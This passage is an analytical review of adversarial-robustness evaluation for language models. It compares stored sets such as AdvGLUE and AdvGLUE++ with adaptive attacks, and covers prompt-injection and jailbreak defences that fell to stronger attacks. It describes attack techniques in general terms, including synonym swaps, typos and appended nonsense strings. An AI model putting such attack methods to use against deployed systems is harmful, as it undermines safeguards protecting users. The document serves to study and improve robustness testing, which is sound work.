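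Filtering is harder to rule out as an explanation. AdvGLUE's transfer rule, limit on changed words and human vote together removed about nine in ten of the word-level examples on SST-2. Wang and colleagues describe no such filters for AdvGLUE++. Dropping the transfer rule should have made the new set easier, because it let in examples that exploit the quirks of a single surrogate model. But without the human vote, the set also let in texts whose correct answer had changed, which should have made it look harder, because a model that reads those texts properly is marked wrong. The published scores don't show which effect is larger.

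The reported performance drops also lack a matched baseline. For all three new collections, Wang and colleagues subtract GPT-4's score from the same clean accuracy, 87.61%, which they measured on the originals of AdvGLUE's examples. But the new texts derive from a different selection of originals. GPT-4 may have failed on some of these even without the alterations, so the 31.97-point drop on the Alpaca texts may include errors that the attack did not cause.

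A cleaner experiment would run the same five attacks on BERT and on Alpaca, starting from the same sentences, and put both sets of altered sentences through the same filters. It would then test GPT-4 on both sets and on the original sentences. Without that experiment, the best evidence for rebuilding the test set is the comparison of word-level attacks. That comparison suggests that AdvGLUE made GPT-4 look more robust than it was, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

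### AdvGLUE++ as a fixed set

Wang and colleagues note that their platform can generate more examples for AdvGLUE++ automatically, and they planned to keep new ones private so that developers could not train on them. But other researchers adopted the set that was already public. *LUNA* (2023) used it within months to test ways of detecting adversarial inputs. *MultiTrust* (2024) gave it, along with AdvGLUE, to models that also accept images, and the best of them scored 62.5%. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) listed the two sets together as a standard for evaluating language models.

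The largest reuse of AdvGLUE++ is on a public testing platform from the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI). *aiXamine* (2025) lists 38,054 AdvGLUE++ texts, exactly the size of the 2023 set without MNLI-mm, so the platform appears to have taken all the texts for the remaining five tasks. QCRI marks each reply against the label of the original, unaltered sentence. In August 2026, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues published scores in *aiXamine* for 20 models on these texts and on 576 of AdvGLUE's public practice examples. The table shows five models' average scores across the five tasks. The leaderboard lists the first two as Gemini 3 and GPT-5 and the fourth as Claude-4.5, but an appendix shows that the smaller versions named in the table were tested.

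| Model | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ | RTE, old | RTE, rebuilt | SST-2, old | SST-2, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4 | 68.9 | 90.1 | 52.8 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.2 | 64.0 | 90.1 | 52.8 | 72.3 | 82.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3 | 67.1 | 87.7 | 57.7 | 79.1 | 82.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.1 | 51.1 | 88.9 | 45.7 | 67.6 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 70.0 | 60.2 | 84.0 | 42.2 | 56.1 | 66.4 |

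Like GPT-4 in 2023, all 20 models average lower on AdvGLUE++ than on AdvGLUE but score higher on the AdvGLUE++ version of SST-2. None gets above 58% on the rebuilt RTE texts, where each question has two possible answers. Gemini 3 Flash gets 90% of AdvGLUE's RTE examples right, so it would be odd if word swaps aimed at three small models from 2023 still reduced it to guessing. Faulty labels explain the low RTE scores at least as easily as a weakness that has persisted through three years of progress.

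Reusing the set can also lead researchers to misread results. AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ are both adversarial, but Deniz and colleagues describe AdvGLUE as "clean conditions" and AdvGLUE++ as the adversarial test. They conclude that larger models lose much of their advantage under attack, although their comparison contains no unaltered text.

That gap affects one of their main findings. They report that Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.9 on the two sets combined, while a version trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.6. They interpret the drop as a collapse in robustness, arguing that such training makes the model overconfident and therefore easy to mislead. But guessing would score around 47 on these five tasks. A score of 2.6 suggests that most replies contained no label the scoring program could recognise, which could happen just as easily on unaltered sentences. Testing the same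 model on the original sentences would show whether it does.

In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) studied low-rank compression, which replaces each large table of weights in a model with two smaller ones that approximate it. They measured how far accuracy fell between unaltered GLUE examples and AdvGLUE++ on three tasks. Accuracy fell less with two of the three compression methods than it did for the full LLaMA-2 13B model, and they conclude that compression generally improves robustness.

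The smaller fall in accuracy has at least two other possible causes. A compressed model that does worse on ordinary text has less accuracy to lose. The stored examples may also miss the compressed model's weak points, because they came from attacks on LLaMA's descendants, which may resemble the full LLaMA-2 more than a compressed copy with different weights. In that case, the smaller fall wouldn't show that the compressed model has fewer weak points. Researchers could check by running a fresh attack on each compressed model, but not by using a stored set, even one built with recent surrogates.

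### Rebuilding for each model

If AdvGLUE was out of date for GPT-4 after two years, AdvGLUE++ should by now be out of date for the models on QCRI's leaderboard. This reasoning implies that every generation of models needs a new test set. Later collections have mostly tested other things instead. *Robustness in Large Language Models* lists PromptBench, which alters the instructions given to a model rather than the text it has to classify, and R2ATA, which tests reasoning.

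In *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the test set for every model they tested. They argue that AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ "cannot genuinely measure" a target model's robustness because their texts are carried over from other models, and they object to the computation needed to build such sets. Their method, PromptAttack, prompts the target to write its own adversarial examples, which takes only a few queries and no access to weights or probabilities.

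The prompt contains the original text with its correct label, a request for a new sentence that keeps the meaning but should receive a different label, and an instruction on how to change the text. The instruction specifies one of nine kinds of change, such as altering at most two letters, replacing at most two words with synonyms, adding a meaningless user name at the end, or paraphrasing the whole sentence. Two automatic checks, on the share of words changed and on similarity of meaning, replace rewrites that stray too far with the original sentence. One favourable review described a film as "kind of heartwarming, nonetheless", and GPT-3.5 labelled it negative when the string "@kjdjq2" was added to the end.

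On SST-2, the attack success rate against GPT-3.5 was 33.04% with stored adversarial examples and 75.23% with PromptAttack. On QQP, the rates were 14.76% and 39.61%. Xu and colleagues take such differences as evidence that the stored sets understate the model's weakness.

Some of the gain may come from making more attempts. The stronger form of PromptAttack tries several kinds of change on each sentence and counts a success if any of them works, whereas each stored example is tried only once. Nine independent attempts that each succeeded 14% of the time would together succeed on about 74% of sentences (1 − 0.86⁹). The higher figure is still valid, since a real attacker can also try more than once, but unlike the stored set's figure, it measures how often a model fails when somebody keeps looking for a version that fools it.

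## The case that only adaptive attacks measure robustness

Supporters of adaptive attacks argue that a model can pass even a carefully checked fixed test and still fail on variants of the same texts that the test doesn't include. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues conclude in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that testing a defence only with attacks that take no account of it "is of very limited utility".

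### Why a stored score is an upper bound

The argument follows from the definition of worst-case accuracy, which credits a model with a text only if it is right on every allowed version. Let aᵢ be the stored rewrite of text xᵢ, and suppose that it belongs to the allowed versions B(xᵢ). A minimum over a set can't exceed the value at any one member, so

min over x′ in B(xᵢ) of 1[f(x′) = yᵢ] ≤ 1[f(aᵢ) = yᵢ]

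Averaging both sides over all the texts gives

worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy on the stored rewrites

In a hypothetical example, a model classifies 900 of 1,000 texts correctly. When tested on one stored rewrite of each text, it gets 800 right. An attacker then uses the model's outputs to search for an error on every text, and fails to find one on only 300. The stored rewrites show only that the model's worst-case accuracy is somewhere between zero and 80%, while the search narrows that range to between zero and 30%.

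Combining the two results can also lower the bound. If the stored rewrites fooled the model on 40 of the 300 surviving texts, those 40 aren't robust either, and the bound falls to 26%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend scoring each input against whichever attack works best on it. Two attacks that each leave a model with 50% accuracy may together reduce its accuracy to 0% if they succeed on different halves of the test set.

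A larger stored set of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. In an ordinary test, sampling error can push the score either way, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that a score under one particular attack is wrong in a known direction, because the attack can miss errors but can't find errors that don't exist. They call the size of the mistake the model's obscurity to that attack:

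obscurity = accuracy under the attack − worst-case accuracy

A model's obscurity usually can't be computed because it depends on the worst-case accuracy, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound. In the example, the model's obscurity to the stored rewrites is at least 80 − 30 = 50 points. Uesato and colleagues judge a test by whether it would have found errors if there were any.

Random rewrites cannot replace a search for failures either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly.

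### Conditions on the stored texts

The inequality holds only if the stored texts are valid. If 100 of the 200 rewrites marked as failures changed the correct answer, and the model gave the new answer, those 100 are not evidence against the model. The stored test then no longer rules out a worst-case accuracy of 90%. Mislabelled texts can therefore push a score below the true worst-case accuracy.

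Adaptive attacks need valid texts just as much. In the example, the search turned 600 right answers into wrong ones, and somebody would have to read those 600 rewrites to know how many changed the meaning. If a third did, the bound would rise from 30% to 50%, which is still far below 80%.

A model's score on a fixed set is an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy only for the inputs the set covers. Suppose the makers of a set start with 1,000 inputs and keep only the 200 on which their surrogate models failed. If the target model gets 80 of those right, it scores 40%, and its worst-case accuracy on those 200 is at most 40%. Nobody has tested it on the other 800, so the upper bound on its worst-case accuracy for all 1,000 is (800 + 80)/1,000 = 88%. That accuracy could easily be 60%, well above the model's score on the set.

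AdvGLUE is largely a set of this kind, because most of its examples had to fool all the surrogates. GPT-4's score on it is therefore an upper bound on the model's worst-case accuracy on the kept examples, but may overstate or understate its worst-case accuracy on such texts in general. AdvGLUE++ has several versions of many source texts, and the published scores count each version separately. This usually makes the scores higher than if the model had to be right on every version of a text.

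Training on the stored examples, by contrast, leaves the inequality intact. A model that has memorised them all scores 100%, which is a valid but uninformative upper bound on its robustness.

Even a perfect search covers only the changes its designer allowed. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) separates this source of error from failures of the search. The paper describes a two-class model that makes no errors inside the searched region but misclassifies every input just outside it, so the measured risk is zero when the true risk is one. Similarly, an attack limited to swapping synonyms does not measure robustness to paraphrases, however well it adapts to the model.

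### What a failed attack leaves open

An adaptive attack can also miss errors, so the example's count of 300 surviving texts is another upper bound on the number on which the model is robust. Only a proof or a check of every version of a text can guarantee that the model is robust on it.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, made such a complete check on small sentiment classifiers. They allowed either up to three typos, each replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, or up to three synonym swaps from a fixed list. That left few enough versions of each sentence to try them all, at most 1,436,026 for typos and 5,136 for synonyms. They also ran HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's weights, under the same limits. The table shows accuracy in percent.

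| Training method | Typos, HotFlip | Typos, all versions | Synonyms, HotFlip | Synonyms, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.5 | 10.3 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| On HotFlip's own examples | 74.9 | 25.8 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| For provable robustness | 73.1 | 73.1 | 77.2 | 76.5 |

When tested on typos with HotFlip, the model trained on HotFlip's examples looks like the best of the three, but in the complete check it scores 47 points below the model trained for provable robustness. In one case that HotFlip had missed, changing "seen" to "sern" flipped the prediction. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a model with the same attack used to train it, because the model can learn to resist one search method while keeping its weak points. HotFlip used the tested model's internals, but nobody had adjusted it to the defence, so it was not a full adaptive attack.

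For synonyms, the attack's estimate was within about two points of the true value for all three models. Each sentence had at most a few thousand versions, so the attack had far fewer to miss. The error may not be this small for word substitution in general, because Jia and colleagues allowed substitutions throughout full-length reviews, which have vastly more versions.

Proofs also have drawbacks. Jia and colleagues could certify 1,000 reviews in five seconds, while their attack on the same reviews took over three hours. But the network needed special training, which lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. Huang and colleagues tested only networks with few layers and expect the method's bounds to become looser as layers are added. Carlini and colleagues add that a proof usually covers only the inputs checked.

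Nobody has a useful lower bound on the robustness of large language models, so the claim that adaptive attacks "measure" robustness is too strong if it means that they determine its value. Carlini and colleagues defend these attacks more modestly, arguing that the only reason to believe in a defence without a proof is that capable people have tried hard to break it and failed.

### Image defences that fell to direct attack

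This view comes from image classification, where researchers proposed many defences and others soon broke most of them. The allowed changes there are simple: an attacker may alter each pixel's brightness by a small amount, such as 8 steps out of 255, which leaves the picture looking the same to a person.

The standard attack follows the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel so as to increase the model's error. The attacker moves every pixel a small step in that direction, pulls back any pixel that has gone beyond the limit, and repeats:

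new image = clip(image + step size × sign of the gradient)

If a defence makes the gradient useless, this attack fails even though the images that would fool the model are still there.

Athalye and colleagues looked for this effect in the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They examined all nine that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access but offered no proof. They found that seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. Some contained a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some ran so many computations in a row that the gradient vanished or exploded. With attacks designed to get around these obstacles, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

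In one of the seven, called thermometer encoding, the network receives each pixel as a row of ones and zeros instead of a number. A brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The code changes in jumps, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Models that combined the encoding with training on adversarial examples had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when they ran the model but replaced it with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%. The same training without the encoding gave about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust.

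The defence's original results contained a warning sign. Adversarial examples transferred from another model cut the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack cut it only to 80%. An attacker with full access can also use the transferred examples, so a direct attack that does worse than they do isn't working properly. Carlini and colleagues recommend a transfer test for this reason. Stored examples can therefore help check whether an adaptive attack is working, though they can't replace one that is.

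Uesato and colleagues studied several defences whose strongest original test used adversarial examples made against a surrogate model, as AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ also do. They repeated those tests and then attacked the defended models directly. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Defence | How it works | On surrogate examples | Under direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level guided denoiser | A second network cleans the image first | 75 | 0 |
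| PixelDefend | Shifts the image towards typical training images | 75 | about 10 |
| Random padding and resizing | Changes the image's size and margins at random | 36 | about 1 |
| JPEG compression | Compresses the image to remove small alterations | 15 | 0 |

The denoiser had won a public competition against more than 100 attacks made without access to it. Its designers had tested it on images that fooled the undefended classifier. Uesato and colleagues treated the denoiser and classifier as one network, followed the gradient through both, and made the classifier mislabel every image. They argue that when test examples are made against a surrogate model, a target with no robustness can score anywhere between zero and its accuracy on unmodified images, depending on how closely the surrogate resembles it.

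Not every defence failed. One model was trained on adversarial examples generated afresh throughout training, rather than on a stored collection, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce its accuracy below 47%. Uesato and colleagues attacked a model of this type with a search that doesn't use gradients. For only 0.2% of images, this search succeeded where the gradient attack had failed. Two quite different searches therefore found nearly the same errors, which doesn't prove that they found them all but makes it less likely that either missed many.

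### Thirteen defences tested with adaptive attacks

After these results, more researchers tested their defences with adaptive attacks. The share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of all 13 to well below what the original papers had reported. Most of the defended models were no more robust than an undefended one.

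The original tests had failed for fairly ordinary reasons. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own. Others had their attack maximise a quantity that didn't correspond to a wrong answer, so even a perfect search could have failed to find one. The attacks that worked were usually simpler than those in the original papers and used well-known tools. No single attack would have broken all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing can't be automated.

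The researchers chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so breaking all 13 does not show how often defences fail in general. They did report every defence they had selected, though, and the designers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked. (The designers of the thirteenth did not reply.) The result is awkward for supporters of adaptive testing as well as of fixed sets, because a paper's statement that its attack was adaptive turned out to be little evidence that its defence was robust. The quality of the test depended on how much thought had gone into breaking that particular defence.

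### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported the same pattern for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). They studied defences against jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, and prompt injections, in which text that the model reads while working for a user, such as an email, diverts it to somebody else's purpose. Most designers had tested their defences on stored collections of malicious prompts that had worked on earlier models, or with general-purpose automated attacks that used little compute.

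Nasr and colleagues chose 12 defences of four types:

- instructions added to the model's prompt
- further training on known attacks
- separate filters that screen what goes into or comes out of the model
- checks that depend on a secret the attacker doesn't know

The researchers prepared four families of attack, based on gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human effort, and for each defence chose the one they thought most likely to succeed. They ran an online competition with over 500 participants for the human attacks. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They also checked the successes by hand to make sure that none came merely from exploiting flaws in the scoring program.

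Most of the 12 defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. At least three of the filters were fine-tuned BERT-type classifiers, the kind of model that AdvGLUE's makers attacked, although these filters had a different task, detecting malicious prompts.

The rise in attack success from near zero to above 90% has more than one cause. The new attacks were adaptive, but they also had far larger budgets, and some of the original tests were weak searches rather than fixed sets. The study therefore shows that the published tests were poor, but it doesn't separate the effect of using fixed examples from the effect of searching with too little effort. Nasr and colleagues also followed each defence's own test procedure, and they warn that their figures can't be used to compare defences.

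On a selection of their cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. A tester who ran only the search would therefore have underestimated the success rate. Nasr and colleagues accept that no test of this kind can prove a defence robust, and that the best outcome for its designer is that a serious attempt to break it fails.

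Later studies found gaps of very different sizes. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) took the highest attack success rate against each defence and averaged the results. On one small model, the average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and on another the gap was 11.5 points. But the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases from a subset described as vulnerable, so some of the increase may come from the choice of cases.

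A defence can also do well in adaptive tests. *SecOPD* (2026) tests its new defence and an existing one, Meta-SecAlign, against an attacker that learns from the defended model. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Basic adaptive attack | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9 | 5.5 | 94.0 |
| SecOPD | 1.3 | 0.2 | 9.0 |

The basic adaptive attack was weaker than the fixed attacks against both defences, so adapting to the model doesn't by itself make an attack strong. The trained attacker separated the two defences far more clearly than either of the other tests did. Its 9.0% against SecOPD is a good result for that defence, but the figure comes from SecOPD's own designers, and the figures that Tramèr and colleagues later overturned also came from designers testing their own defences.

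Two defences can rank in opposite orders under fixed and adaptive attacks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two training methods, ACT and BCT. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better against fixed attacks, but an adaptive attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT. On the smaller Gemma-4-E4B-it, both methods reduced the success rate of fixed attacks to nearly zero, but neither withstood an adaptive prompt-injection attack.

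### From misuse defences to text classifiers

All this evidence concerns images or malicious prompts, and a defender of AdvGLUE could object that swapping synonyms in a film review is different. *Position* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) describes several of the differences. An attack on a sentiment classifier must preserve the review's sentiment, because changing the sentiment also changes the correct label. A chatbot's rule against giving dangerous instructions applies whatever the user writes, so researchers usually let the attacker write anything. The success of an attack on a chatbot is also harder to determine, because somebody has to judge whether the reply is really harmful.

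The upper-bound argument still holds despite these differences because it depends only on taking the minimum over the allowed versions. For a jailbreak defence, those versions are all the prompts an attacker might use to make a forbidden request, and the defence holds for that request only if none of them works. A list of old prompts can miss the one that works, just as a list of old synonym swaps can. Results also still depend on the surrogate. Jin and colleagues' BERT classifier withstood borrowed film reviews but failed under direct attack, much like the image defences.

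The size of the gap on misuse defences doesn't carry over to text classifiers. A jailbreaker can use any words, while an attacker restricted to a few synonyms has far fewer options. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, switching from typos to synonyms cut the largest gap between the attack's estimate and the true figure from 49 points to two. Estimating how much AdvGLUE overstates a newer model's robustness therefore requires measurements on text classifiers, because it can't be inferred from a rise in attack success from near zero to above 90% on misuse defences.

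Much of the history also concerns defences that disrupted the attacker's search, but GPT-4 had no special defence against altered film reviews. The remaining, simpler problem is that GPT-4 differs from the surrogates and may have weak points that they lack.

Attackers may find it easier to search thoroughly for inputs that fool a text classifier than for ones that break a chatbot. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that gradient attacks on images could reliably break undefended models of any size, while automated attacks on language models often have success rates well below 100% even without a defence. They take this as a sign that current attacks overestimate robustness. Someone attacking a text classifier must also choose among separate words, which makes gradients less helpful,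 but they have a definite goal, getting the wrong label, and often a finite list of substitute words.

It is also easier to check whether an attack searches well when its target is a classifier. If there is no limit on the changes, the attacker can replace a favourable review with an unfavourable one. The classifier will rightly call the new review negative, but this counts as an error against the old label. The success rate should therefore reach 100%, and a lower rate means the attack is flawed. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check doesn't work for chatbots, because current automated attacks can fail even with no limits.

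Checking that an attack is valid, however, is harder for classifiers than for jailbreaks. Any prompt is a legitimate jailbreak attempt, and the hard part is judging the reply. A classifier's output is easy to score, but altering the text may make its original label wrong. An automatic search that counts any change of prediction as a success will tend to collect such texts, because they change the predictions of good models as well as bad ones. Supporters of human-checked test sets are right that this is a serious weakness of automatic attacks on text, and the upper-bound argument does not remove it.

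Adaptive attacks can matter even when an attacker has little to gain, as with a model that classifies film reviews. Carlini and colleagues argue that their case extends beyond security to purposes such as preparing for rare accidents and comparing machines with people, because each requires knowing how badly a model can fail. The argument doesn't hold for someone who only wants to know how a model copes with typical rewording. A random sample of a few hundred valid rewrites can estimate that average performance well. AdvGLUE isn't such a sample, because its makers selected mostly for failures.

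## Whether examples made against BERT still fool later models

Most of AdvGLUE's examples had to fool a BERT model and two versions of RoBERTa, so the set can reveal weaknesses in a later model only if some of those failures carry over. Some did when researchers first tested chatbots on it in 2023. GPT-4 did worse on the altered texts than on the originals, but it lost about a third as much accuracy as the best entry on AdvGLUE's leaderboard. Later results are harder to interpret because several studies do not distinguish between a model being fooled and failing to answer in the expected format.

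### Transfer among early models

Before 2023, researchers mostly measured transfer between BERT-type models and older networks, and their results conflicted on which tasks showed more of it. Jin and colleagues found more transfer on inference tasks than on text classification, as did *BERT-ATTACK* (2020). *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) found the reverse. In its tests, an older network correctly classified 52.5% of the Yelp reviews altered to fool BERT, while an older inference model correctly classified 65.1% of the altered MNLI examples. The paper nevertheless describes this result as consistent with Jin and colleagues' findings.

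Researchers also disagreed about whether BERT makes a good surrogate. Jin and colleagues found that examples made against BERT transferred better than those made against less accurate models, while Yuan and colleagues found that they transferred slightly worse. Yuan and colleagues also found that BERT-type models resisted examples made against older networks. They suggest this is because BERT had learned from far more text and splits words into smaller pieces. If the amount of training text explains the resistance, large generative models should also resist examples made against BERT.

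### ChatGPT in February 2023

Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT and nine other models on AdvGLUE's public practice examples and on the third round of ANLI, whose sentences people wrote to fool RoBERTa. The table gives error rates in percent for four of the models. DeBERTa is a later relative of BERT, and GPT-J and BLOOM are open generative models.

| Task | Examples | Guessing | DeBERTa | GPT-J | BLOOM | ChatGPT |
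|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 148 | 50.0 | 66.9 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.9 |
| QQP | 78 | 50.0 | 39.7 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| MNLI | 121 | 66.7 | 64.5 | 73.6 | 73.6 | 32.2 |
| QNLI | 148 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.5 |
| RTE | 81 | 50.0 | 60.5 | 56.8 | 56.8 | 24.7 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 1,200 | 66.7 | 69.3 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 55.3 |

ChatGPT made the fewest errors on every task, but the AdvGLUE samples are small. The 95% margin of error is about ±8.5 points on QQP and ±8 points on SST-2. Wang and colleagues didn't test the unaltered sentences, so nobody can tell how many of ChatGPT's errors the alterations caused.

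GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and BLOOM has 176 billion, yet their error rates are identical on all six tasks. That would happen if both models gave the same single answer to every question in a task. Their scores would then depend only on how many questions have that answer, and the altered wording wouldn't be fooling them because it would have no effect on their answers.

A newer version could also do much worse on a single task. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had an error rate of 55.1% on QQP, compared with 28.2% for the older text-davinci-002, although it made fewer errors on the other five tasks.

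### GPT-4 on the hidden test set

In *DecodingTrust*, also from 2023, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE's hidden test set and on the corresponding original sentences. Accuracy on the original sentences provides the baseline missing from the ChatGPT study. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent and the change in points for three models.

| Task | GPT-4, original | GPT-4, altered | Change, GPT-4 | Change, GPT-3.5 | Change, best leaderboard entry |
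|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.40 | 69.92 | −17.5 | −21.6 | −36.9 |
| QQP | 91.87 | 92.18 | +0.3 | −3.4 | −19.3 |
| MNLI | 83.02 | 69.97 | −13.1 | −10.4 | −27.8 |
| MNLI-mm | 81.15 | 68.03 | −13.1 | −19.9 | −33.8 |
| QNLI | 87.84 | 80.16 | −7.7 | −11.3 | −31.8 |
| RTE | 94.40 | 88.81 | −5.6 | −4.0 | −11.8 |
| **Average** | 87.61 | 78.18 | −9.4 | −11.8 | −26.9 |

(Wang and colleagues print GPT-4's average drop as 8.97 points, but that is the difference for another version of their prompt.)

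Examples made against BERT still lowered GPT-4's scores on five of the six tests. Changing "experienced" to "skilled" in a film review flipped its answer, as did misspelling "unrelated" as "uernlated" in an inference question.

The wording of the prompt sometimes affected accuracy more than the attack did. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a more detailed description of the task, its accuracy on the unaltered QQP questions fell from 85.43% to 61.06%. The adversarial alterations had lowered its accuracy by only 3.4 points.

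They also counted replies that weren't among the permitted answers. With a prompt that warned about typos and swapped synonyms, GPT-3.5 gave such replies to 2.62% of the original texts and 9.82% of the altered ones. The increase could account for up to half of its 14.43-point drop with that prompt. GPT-3.5 often objected that a sentence was jumbled or unclear, which is fair for some of AdvGLUE's texts. GPT-4 rarely objected, but it often called a review "neutral" when the prompt allowed only "positive" or "negative".

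### Which changes still work

Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4 erred on 19.79% of the word-level examples and 31.61% of the sentence-level ones, and they concluded that sentence-level changes transfer better. These error rates include mistakes GPT-4 would have made anyway, since it got 12.4% of the original sentences wrong.

| Method | Change | Had to fool the surrogates | GPT-4 errors (%) | GPT-3.5 errors (%) |
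|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Typos | yes | 9.4 | 19.5 |
| TextFooler | Near-synonyms | yes | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Words proposed by BERT | yes | 23.7 | 31.0 |
| SememePSO | Words with related meanings | yes | 20.9 | 31.7 |
| SemAttack | Mixed word changes | yes | 20.2 | 24.8 |
| T3 | Rephrasing | yes | 22.6 | 31.9 |
| AdvFever | Rephrasing | yes | 27.5 | 39.1 |
| SCPN | Rephrasing | yes | 37.5 | 37.5 |
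| CheckList | Irrelevant additions | no | 33.3 | 42.4 |
| StressTest | Irrelevant additions | no | 37.2 | 50.1 |

Word-level changes may transfer badly because an attack chooses them for their effect on one model. It picks "shrewd" over "smart", for example, if "shrewd" lowers that model's confidence more, but the two words may affect another model differently. Typos no longer seem to reduce GPT-4's accuracy, since it made fewer errors overall on sentences with typos than on the originals.

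But much of the difference between the two averages comes from the irrelevant additions, which did not have to fool BERT or RoBERTa to be included in AdvGLUE. GPT-4's errors on those texts show that it could be distracted, but the texts weren't selected for BERT's failures, so the errors are little evidence of whether those failures carry over.

The gap is smaller among the methods that had to fool the surrogates. GPT-4 erred on an average of 22.4% of the examples from the four word-level methods other than TextBugger, and 29.2% of those from the three rephrasing methods. Without SCPN, the rephrasing average is 25.1%. SCPN's figure probably comes from very few examples, since both models have an error rate of exactly 37.50%. So the 2023 results support the narrower conclusion that typos stopped working, while replaced words and rephrased sentences kept a modest effect.

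### Sentences that people wrote

Some sets of human-written examples fooled later models more often than others. GPT-4 got all 57 AdvSQuAD examples right, and GPT-3.5 missed six. On the ANLI examples in AdvGLUE, however, GPT-4 erred 36.8% of the time and GPT-3.5 61.1%.

ANLI was also the hardest of ChatGPT's six tests. ChatGPT made half as many errors as DeBERTa on AdvGLUE's MNLI examples, but only a fifth fewer on ANLI. Fine-tuned models also did poorly on ANLI. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters. For each old test set, they reported the best score by any model with at least 85% accuracy on the ordinary test data. The best scores on ANLI's three rounds were 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6%, from models that scored about 92% on ordinary data.

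Other test sets from the BERT period had become easy by then. The best models reached 97.9% on Breaking NLI and 98.9% on part of HANS. Gupta and colleagues found that once a set stopped being difficult, models of various types and sizes did well on it.

One possible reason ANLI still fools later models is that its writers looked for misleading ideas, while a program searching through synonyms finds words that happen to change one model's prediction. But ANLI's sentences may also simply be hard. Many models will get a question wrong if it requires careful reasoning, even if its writer was targeting only one of them. Without easier versions of the same sentences for comparison, ANLI scores can't show whether models fail because they share a weakness or because the questions are hard.

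### Successive versions of the same model

In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) studied whether a model becomes more robust when its developer updates it. They later extended the study to 33 versions from three families, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3. Each prompt contains a task description, a question and, in some tests, three worked examples. Any of these parts can be clean or adversarial. The adversarial questions come from AdvGLUE, so the tests in which only the question is adversarial measure how well those older questions still fool newer models.

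Liu and colleagues report a relative measure, the performance drop rate:

drop rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy on adversarial inputs) / clean accuracy

A model that falls from 80% to 60% has a drop rate of 0.25. A negative rate means the model did better on the adversarial inputs.

They conclude that updates do not reliably improve robustness, and some versions did perform worse than their predecessors. On SST-2, without worked examples, three versions of GPT-4 had drop rates between 0.260 and 0.286, while the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo had a drop rate of 0.462. The three versions of GPT-4o stayed between 0.288 and 0.318. AdvGLUE's film reviews therefore still reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's models by over a quarter in late 2024.

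The results for GPT-3.5 show how another kind of failure can be mistaken for fragility. The first two columns of figures below are from Liu and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from them.

| GPT-3.5 version | Clean accuracy on SST-2 (%) | Drop rate | Accuracy on AdvGLUE (%) | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 (0613) | 87.4 | 0.385 | 53.8 | 33.6 |
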